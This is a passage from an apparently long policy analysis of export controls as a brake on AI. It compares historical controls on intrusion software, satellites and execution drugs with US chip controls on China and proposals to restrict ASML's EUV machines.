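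Security researchers objected that the rules could also cover their work, because they did the same things as the spyware companies. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, and a description of how that code works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might then need a licence to explain it to the company. Companies that test their clients' defences also use tools that fit the definition. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over the rules.

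The EU added the entry to its own law by the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal. American negotiators then went back to Wassenaar with security experts on their delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed their definition of the software to be controlled. The United States did not adopt the rule until October 2021.

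The spyware trade meanwhile continued. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, approved the Israeli company NSO Group's sales of its Pegasus spyware to many governments. Hacking Team had a general export licence from Italy until 2016. The rule did give prosecutors grounds to act, though. German investigators searched FinFisher's offices over unlicensed sales to Turkey, and the company became insolvent in 2022. The case suggests that a control can put one supplier out of business with little effect on the market, if another country will license a competitor.

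It also has a lesson for rules about AI research. The 2013 text tried to control a harmful use by describing a technique that defenders also used. Repairing the definition took four years, partly because more than 40 governments had to agree on new wording.

### Satellites and "ITAR-free" products

Satellites are much harder to copy than software. American companies dominated the market in the 1990s and launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by Loral crashed. Loral helped China investigate the cause, as another American company, Hughes, had done after an earlier failure. Congress feared that this advice had improved Chinese missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list, from which the president had removed them in 1996. The law took effect in March 1999 and, according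 to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, also took away the president's authority to reverse the decision.

Satellites then came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. These rules also cover foreign products that contain controlled American parts, so a French company that used even one such part needed American permission to launch its satellite from China. In 2002 Alcatel Space in France began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained none of these parts. One of them went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

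American companies blamed the rules for a large loss of business, but figures for the size of the loss vary widely. They come from the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000), the *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), The Space Review, Breaking Defense and a US Air Force laboratory (2007).

| Where the figure appeared | US share before | US share after |
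|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | 75% of contracts, 1995–99 | 38%, January–July 2000 |
| Los Angeles Times, from an industry association | 75% | 45%, late 2000 |
| Air Force laboratory | 63%, 1996–98 | 41%, 2002–05 |
| The Space Review | 83% | 50% |
| Breaking Defense, from a think tank | About 70% | Under 30%, 2008 |

Some of the figures cover new contracts and others cover revenue, which the industry records in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order. Seven months of contracts is also a small sample, because customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year.

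Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, makes the best case against the industry's account. By 2009 the American share of the market was almost back to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, its highest in the data, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The high share of 1996–98 came largely from satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The collapse of the internet boom in 2000 and 2001 had also bankrupted several American satellite companies. Hoffner accepts that the rules imposed costs but thinks that advocates of reform greatly exaggerated the role of ITAR-free competitors.

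The recovery suggests that the rules did not drive customers away permanently, though Hoffner concedes that the market share might have been even higher without them. In the Air Force survey, companies estimated that licensing problems lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to 17% of the industry's foreign sales. Those companies wanted looser rules, so the estimate is probably too high. American manufacturers seem to have lost some foreign business because of the control, most clearly in China, but kept their lead.

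ITAR-free satellites were also difficult to make. Thales Alenia Space, a large and experienced European company that had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped them by 2013, after a decade of trying to remove American components. A State Department investigation found that its most successful model, though advertised as ITAR-free, had contained controlled American parts all along, because suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had failed to get licences for them.

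The effect on China is less clear. After 1999 Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American controls and chose European ones instead, according to The Space Review. China also kept developing its own satellites and launched its first test navigation satellite in 2000. Hoffner notes that researchers have not yet established how much the rules slowed the Chinese space programme.

In 2011 the State and Defense departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security (Via Satellite, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). Congress changed the law, and most of these satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. But Congress kept the ban on sales to China, so the change did not help the customers who had found ITAR-free satellites most attractive.

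### Europe's control on execution drugs

The execution drugs case is closer to what European advocates of slowing AI have in mind, because Europe used its control over a supply to influence what Americans did in their own country. Most American states with the death penalty used the same three drugs for lethal injection: sodium thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, a second drug to paralyse the muscles and a third to stop the heart.

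The shortage of sodium thiopental began before Europe acted. Hospira, the only American manufacturer, had production problems, and by 2010 some states had run out. Arizona executed Jeffrey Landrigan that October with thiopental from Britain. EU officials were at first reluctant to tighten their rules, according to Global Issues' *BRITAIN* (2010). Britain imposed its own export control on thiopental in November. In 2011 it extended the control to three more drugs and asked the European Commission to act across the EU, as the responsible minister, Prisk, explained in *Letter to Baroness Ashton, High Representative of the European Union*.

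Hospira had hoped to resume production in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that prisons would not get the drug. The company could not give one and left the market in January 2011. That summer the Danish company Lundbeck took steps to keep its pentobarbital, the most obvious alternative, out of American prisons.

The EU's own measure followed on 20 December 2011. It covered eight anaesthetics, including both of these drugs, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Concerns About Lethal Injection Continue to Grow* (2011). Exporters could still sell them to hospitals but first needed authorisation, with assurances that nobody would use the drugs in executions. By then the shortage had delayed or cancelled executions in five states, as DW's *Capital punishment* (2011) reported. The EU rule made an existing shortage harder to overcome, and it is impossible to separate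 its effect from those of Hospira's exit and Lundbeck's decision.

States looked for other drugs. Oklahoma executed a prisoner with pentobarbital in December 2010, within months of running short of thiopental. When Lundbeck cut off supplies of pentobarbital, states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the pharmacies' names secret. Others used midazolam, a common sedative that is less reliable at keeping a person unconscious. Several of those executions went badly, including that of Joseph Wood, who took almost two hours to die in Arizona in 2014. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad in 2025.

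Some states took far longer to adapt. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and September 2024, mainly because it could not get the drugs, and resumed only after passing a secrecy law. Ohio's governor has postponed every execution since 2018, also citing difficulty getting drugs.

Executions nationwide fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but they had been falling since 1999, when there were 98. Had they kept falling at the same average rate, about 6.6% a year, there would have been about 218 from 2011 to 2016. There were 208, only 5% fewer. But 1999 was a peak year, so starting there makes the earlier decline look steep. Compared with the 2006–2010 average of 46 a year, the six-year total was 25% lower. The shortage might therefore have prevented anything from a few executions to several dozen. That range holds only if no other cause changed after 2010, and juries were also imposing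 far fewer death sentences. In 2025 executions rose above 40 again, with 19 in Florida.

Campaigners had a second aim that did not depend on these figures. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* called for a wider ban so that Europe would never again be "complicit in the death penalty". A government can reach that goal by stopping its own companies from exporting the drugs, whatever happens elsewhere. People who want Europe to withhold equipment from AI developers may want to slow development or to avoid taking part in it, but withholding equipment would change the global pace only if it reduced what developers can build.

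Europe had the most influence when restricting a drug's export would also have affected American hospitals. In 2013 Missouri planned to use propofol in an execution. American hospitals need this anaesthetic for millions of operations and get it mostly from Europe. The manufacturer warned that an execution with propofol might lead the EU to restrict exports. Missouri's governor called off the execution, and the state chose a different drug. The threat worked because restrictions would have harmed hospital patients, but that harm would also have made it very hard for the EU to impose them.

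### How long it took to find substitutes

A buyer's loss depends on how much of its supply a control removes and how soon other sources replace it. If a share *s* disappears and others fill the gap at a steady rate over *T* years, the buyer loses, in years' worth of supply,

**loss = *s* × *T* ÷ 2**

A buyer loses three years' worth of supply if it takes six years to overcome a complete cut-off, and about six weeks' worth if it takes three months.

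| | Encryption | Satellites | Execution drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Very easy once someone publishes the code | Hard, even for experienced companies | Easy for a pharmacy with the ingredients |
| Suppliers | Hundreds, but a few American companies set the defaults | A handful | One for thiopental in the United States, few for pentobarbital |
| Time to substitute | Minutes for a determined user, years for most people | About six years to the first "ITAR-free" launch from China | Months in Oklahoma, 13 years in South Carolina |
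| Side effects | Weaker security at home, and flaws that lasted until 2015 | Lost sales, and foreign efforts to avoid American parts | Botched executions and official secrecy |

Ease of copying explains much of the difference between encryption and satellites. AI models and training methods are closer to encryption, since anyone can copy a model's files once its developer has published them. The most advanced chips and the machines that make them are harder to replace than satellites. But some states went without execution drugs for years although the drugs were simple chemicals, so how hard a product is to make can't be the whole explanation.

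The suppliers' own interests explain much of the rest. Prisons bought tiny quantities of these drugs, and a company that sold to them risked its reputation for almost no revenue. Drug companies therefore often went further than the law required. In 2016 Pfizer blocked sales of its products for executions, although the EU's rules didn't cover most of those products. No drug company lobbied for permission to supply drugs for executions. The software and satellite companies were losing customers they badly wanted, and they campaigned until the US government relented, which took about eight years for the 40-bit limit and 15 for satellites. AI developers are among the best customers that chipmakers and their suppliers have ever had, so a government that blocked sales to them would have to resist pressure from its own industry for as long as it wanted the control to last.

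## Controls on AI chips, chipmaking tools and models since 2018

The American controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a test of whether withholding inputs slows AI development. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips it needs to build frontier AI, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. But these controls target a country that was already behind, so their effects are better evidence about who leads than about how fast frontier AI advances.

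### How the controls grew

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse the next year, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department went much further and began to require licences for the tools that make advanced chips, and for AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as its best chips but had slower links. A year later the department stopped considering link speed, so the rules covered these chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the computing speed of its H100 but plenty of memory, making it better suited to running finished models than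 to training new ones.

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging such purchases. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist.

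Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said a new rule would keep them from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller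 projects. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

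### From machines to chips

Without EUV, SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines. Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, began mass-producing that generation in 2018. To print such fine patterns with DUV, SMIC has to expose some layers several times, which takes longer and makes misalignment more likely. Chinese manufacturers have been upgrading old ASML machines for this work, according to AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026), and ASML still sells them equipment and maintains it.

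Extra steps also tend to lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects occur at random,

**yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)**

For a given density of defects, doubling a chip's area squares its yield, the share of chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's most advanced AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Only about 16% of chips twice as large would work, so making its chips bigger is an expensive way for Huawei to compensate for coarser circuits.

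In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei's total output of compute is therefore roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

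Chinese factories can make fewer chips than even Huawei's past sales suggest. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. Huawei had sold 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so those sales needed about 2.4 million dies, and TSMC could in principle have supplied most of them.

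Cottier and Bye also used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that its power build-out could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but China still has to make or buy the chips.

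There is strong evidence that the controls on chipmaking machines have kept Chinese chips slower and scarcer than they would otherwise be, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply.

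Renting computing power abroad probably mattered more. According to figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Chinese companies had remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than the 2026 production of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, which is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s if each chip counts as half an H100. This access remained open until the November rule, so studies of the controls before then can only show the effects of a partial restriction.

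### Making do with fewer chips

In late 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, which partly made up for the H800's reduced link speed. The chip shortage still mattered to DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

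Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. A developer that distills an American model needs fewer chips to reach a similar level, but it depends on someone else building the better model first.

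OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that their safeguards helped prevent the Chinese company Z.AI from releasing its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned. The new limits on renting chips could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

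Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to anonymous sources. This forecast is the most direct reported link between a chip control and slower model development, but it applies only if the new rule cuts off that access completely.

### How far behind Chinese models are

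The best Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download, so most estimates compare open models with the closed ones American companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

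Other comparisons give larger gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) looked only at cybersecurity skills, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 led the open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives its July estimate of the gap and reports that it has broadly held since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from Epoch and from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang directly compared the two countries' leading laboratories.

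| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, open and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla | General ability and task length, open and closed models, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, open and closed models, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity skills, open and closed models, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading American and Chinese laboratories, November 2026 | 6–9 months |

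The gap seems to have narrowed while the controls were in force. AISI had put it at six to ten months for most of 2025. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and comparisons over long periods are difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its own time.

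The gap may now widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible lag of up to nine months. Moonshot's forecast suggests how this could happen. A model's lag grows by a day each day until its developer releases a better one, which is why K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in 29 days. If Moonshot kept launching models two months behind the frontier, a six-month interval between releases would mean an average lag of five months. A one-year interval would mean an average lag of eight months, and the lag would reach 14 months just before each launch. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, since its developers release models at different times.

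### What the gap leaves out

A gap of three to nine months is surprisingly small given China's shortage of compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If compute alone determined progress, and training compute grew fourfold a year, a sevenfold disadvantage would leave China 17 months behind (ln 7 ÷ ln 4 = 1.4 years). Distillation and rented chips probably explain some of why the actual gap is smaller. A company can also concentrate its chips on one large training run, so its best model may lag less than the national total would imply.

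The controls may still have slowed China, which might have caught up without them. But the remaining gap may have other causes. American laboratories earn far more revenue, as Wang points out, and use it to hire talented researchers from around the world, including many from China, so they would probably have led without any controls.

Open models can evidently lag the frontier for reasons other than export controls, such as how much a company chooses to spend on a model it will give away. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, trailed the frontier by 177 days, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though no export control limits how many chips Amazon can buy. Raschka also compared only publicly released models, and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

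Distillation makes the gap even harder to interpret. If Chinese developers learn from each new American model, they may stay about the same number of months behind whether American progress is fast or slow. The gap could then stay stable even if the pace of both countries changed a lot.

### Should the controls be tighter?

An AI Policy Bulletin article, republished by CNAS, argues that the Netherlands should further restrict ASML's exports and servicing. It argues that controlling chipmaking machines matters more than controlling any particular chip, which makes sense because one machine can produce chips for many years. It also warns that China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so Dutch equipment could indirectly add to the military threat to the Netherlands.

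ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that overly strict controls make China develop its own machines sooner. ASML has an interest in looser controls, since China has recently accounted for about a third of its sales. But Fouquet also told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that the lack of EUV would leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

Some evidence supports Fouquet's warning. China plans to invest $532 billion in computing capacity over five years, Hart reports, and DeepSeek reportedly intends to install 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. A laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, though it had not produced a working chip by the end of that year. Beijing had been pursuing chip self-sufficiency since well before 2018, so it would have funded much of this anyway. But the controls changed what Chinese AI companies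 wanted to buy. These companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and when they could no longer rely on getting them, Huawei gained customers for its worse ones, much as German feed-in tariffs gave solar manufacturers a market for panels that were still too expensive.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. If Somala and Bye are right, Chinese substitutes will not close the gap in chips before 2030, and until then tighter controls would probably deprive China of more compute than they would prompt it to create. Fouquet's argument is stronger over 15 years, because if China built its own lithography industry, the Dutch and Americans could no longer keep it from getting the machines. How much that loss of control matters depends on how soon one expects AI to have its largest effects.

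### The order on Anthropic's models

The United States has also restricted access to models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, briefly the most capable system in the world. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), an American export-control order then suspended access until 1 July, leaving foreign users without Anthropic's top models for almost three weeks.

The order controlled who could use the models but did not restrict their development. If foreign customers still supplied about a third of Anthropic's revenue, as in 2025, and all of that revenue had stopped, the company would have lost roughly 2% of a year's sales. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. There is no sign of a delay, though nobody outside the company can rule out a small one.

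Foreign companies had reason to want models that the US government could not cut off. A customer who downloads an open model can keep using it whatever its developer's government later decides. Fifteen days after access returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. If such orders become common, they could shift business from American to Chinese developers.

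### Where the withheld chips went

None of these controls has visibly slowed progress at the frontier. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of general capabilities, above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues also report that the rate of improvement has risen since late 2024, when laboratories began to release models that reason at length before answering. American companies held the lead throughout, so controls on China could affect the frontier only indirectly.

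Chip controls could affect the global pace indirectly, through American politics. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can safely slow down because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. If that is right, chip controls could make an American slowdown safer by preserving that advantage. They would change the global pace in this way only if American laboratories did slow down.

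Chip controls probably have almost no direct effect on the world's compute. AI chips have been scarce for most of this period, so when Nvidia could not sell to China, other customers were waiting. The same seems to be happening with rented chips. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the hourly price of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. The fall may have had other causes, but if the new rule contributed, it made compute slightly cheaper for everyone else, including frontier laboratories, and displacement would be close to one or even above it.

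Withholding chipmaking machines can reduce the total supply of chips, because it can keep factories from opening. If EUV machines had let Huawei produce five times as much compute in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia would together have produced about 15% more than they did. When compute grows fourfold a year, a permanent loss of that size delays its growth by about five weeks. Five weeks overstates the delay at the frontier, because ASML might have had to take the machines from other customers, and the extra chips would have gone to Chinese developers, who were behind. The leading American laboratories train their models on chips from TSMC, and export controls have not stopped TSMC from buying EUV machines.

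## How withholding ASML's machines would affect AI compute

If Europe stopped supplying TSMC with EUV machines, the loss would fall on the companies that set the global pace of AI development. The controls on China were never meant to hurt those companies. The size and timing of the loss would depend on how many machines chipmakers already have and who would face shortages first.

### Why leading-edge chips need EUV

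A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives the formula that limits how fine the pattern can be:

**smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind, and the best of them use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. If k₁ is 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but it uses 13.5-nanometre light, so with the same k₁ it can print features of about 12 nanometres.

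Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use TSMC processes of the 5-nanometre generation or newer for their current AI chips, according to Epoch AI. On a 3-nanometre wafer, about 20 of the 70 or so printed layers need EUV, as Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, explains. Patel runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. AI chips also need fast memory, and the three main memory makers are moving production from DUV to EUV, according to Sterling and Vifflin, in *Could AI chip boom make ASML Europe's first trillion-dollar firm?*

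ASML's monopoly came about partly by chance. *Challenges to Chokepoints* (Dylan) traces it to 1996, when the US Congress cut funding for EUV research. Intel set up a consortium to continue the work, and ASML joined in 1999 when the consortium merged with ASML's European research group. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the other big lithography companies. ASML then bought the only American company with a licence to the technology.

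Newcomers would also find the machine extremely hard to copy. Its light source hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. ASML's engineers work beside the machines in customers' factories, and some repairs require skills they can learn only from experience.

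### What chipmakers could use instead

Canon has spent years developing nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light. The stamps wear out too quickly for leading-edge production, and Dylan reports that analysts don't expect the method to replace EUV soon. Electron beams can draw very fine patterns but work slowly.

Repeated DUV exposures are the most realistic fallback, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips that way. TSMC could also return to its older factories. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while Patel puts the coming Rubin chip at about 5,000 trillion. Some of that gain comes from better design, which Nvidia could also use on the older process. Patel thinks the real gap is even wider than these figures, and expects a return to 7 nanometres only if compute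 becomes scarce enough to justify higher costs and electricity use. A European cut-off could create that scarcity. A ban that covered only EUV machines would still allow this fallback, and ASML makes about twice as many of its best DUV machines as EUV machines.

Patel thinks China may have some working EUV machines by 2030. The first ones would probably need years of improvement, since ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and mass production began only around 2020. Chinese chipmakers would also get the machines first.

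### Proposals to use ASML as a brake

Some advocates of slower AI development want Europe to let ASML service only chip factories that allow only compliant AI companies to use their chips. Their main argument is that an AI company can move to a country with looser rules but would still need chips. A condition on servicing would also cover machines that ASML sold years ago.

PauseAI, a campaign group, made a stricter demand at a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. It wants ASML to supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, let an independent commission verify their compliance, and require the same of their own business customers. PauseAI argues that this would still allow AI in medicine and climate research.

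In a 2026 article in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed selling ASML's most advanced machines only to law-abiding organisations whose AI work is safe, sustainable, peaceful and under democratic control. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) says their main target was Terafab, the chip plant Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports that Musk has already been in contact with ASML's chief executive about the plant. Van Gerven shares Maheshwari and Barten's concern about AI but thinks only international agreements can restrain it.

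The effect of these proposals depends almost entirely on what a customer has to do to qualify. If customers had to obey the AI Act, the leading laboratories could qualify with few changes and AI would hardly slow down. If they had to join a moratorium, none of the leading laboratories would qualify while they kept developing frontier models, and the condition would amount to a ban. None of these proposals could therefore slow AI more than a complete cut-off would.

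A refusal aimed only at Terafab would have much less effect. ASML cannot make enough machines for everyone who wants them, so it would sell Terafab's share to other chipmakers, and their chips would mostly go to AI as well.

Other Europeans see the machines as leverage in trade disputes with the United States. Their threat would work best if Washington made concessions before Europe had to carry it out. People who want to slow AI need Europe either to keep withholding the machines or to get AI developers to accept limits in exchange for them. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials and concluded that ASML alone gives the Netherlands little leverage.

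### From ASML to an AI developer

If the Dutch government licensed each EUV machine on condition that only approved AI developers used the chips it made, ASML would have little trouble keeping track of the machines. It has only a handful of EUV customers, and a machine that arrives in pieces on several aircraft and needs ASML's engineers to run would be very hard to resell in secret.

TSMC would then have to check who orders chips. It could recognise an AI chip from its design, because AI chips are unusually large and need a lot of fast memory, but it might not know the real buyer, as the secret purchases on Huawei's behalf showed.

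Nvidia and other chip designers would have to track their products through server makers and resellers to data centres. The smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China shows that such tracking works poorly when buyers have a strong motive to cheat. Data-centre owners would also need to know what their tenants were doing, because a developer can rent chips through a subsidiary, or rent them to answer customers' questions and later use them to train a model.

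Small leaks would add up along the way. If 5% of the chips slipped past the checks at each of the three handovers after the factory, unapproved developers would end up with

**1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%**

of them. The true figure could be much higher, because the developers that failed to qualify would be looking for exactly these gaps.

Enforcement would be harder still. If an AI developer broke the rules, the Dutch government could punish TSMC by withholding ASML's machines, but that would also hurt Apple, carmakers and every other TSMC customer. Europe faced a similar problem with propofol, where a restriction aimed at American prisons would have harmed hospital patients.

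A condition on the sale of a machine becomes less effective after delivery. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. To keep influence over a factory for as long as it uses the machine, Europe would have to attach the condition to spare parts and repairs.

Capping the share of EUV wafers that each factory may use for AI chips would be easier to check, because inspectors could visit a few plants and would not need to know who ended up with the chips. The cap would also apply to machines already in use, but it would treat careful and reckless developers the same way.

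### Machines in use and on order

Published figures for ASML's EUV output range from about 40 to 70 machines a year, partly because they describe different years. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 sales in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. In March, Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which now looks too low.

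Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding a year's output to the middle of that range gives about 340 at the end of 2026. Under ASML's plans, the total would reach 425 by the end of 2027 and 535 by the end of 2028.

In October ASML said its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers want to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML's backlog at the end of 2025 was €38.8 billion, more than its sales for the year, and EUV machines made up 65% of it (Tom's Hardware).

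The queue for ASML's machines is long, so a buyer would be waiting for any machine that Europe withheld. For the same reason, a new rule that exempted orders ASML had already accepted might stop few deliveries before 2029.

The machines are also getting faster. ASML's latest standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and ASML upgrades older machines in customers' factories to the same specification. ASML first shipped the older model in 2021 and brought the newer one up to full speed in 2025, an improvement of roughly 8% a year. If deliveries of new machines stopped but ASML could still sell upgrades, this source of growth would remain.

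### How much of the machines' output goes to AI

The AI industry could make up for missing machines by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, but more than 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and more than 90% of the fast memory. A shortage of EUV machines therefore probably did not limit AI that year.

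Patel offers a way to estimate the share for 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt and runs Nvidia's Rubin chips needs wafers that pass through EUV machines about 2 million times in total. If a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, the number of machines working for a year is

**2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4**

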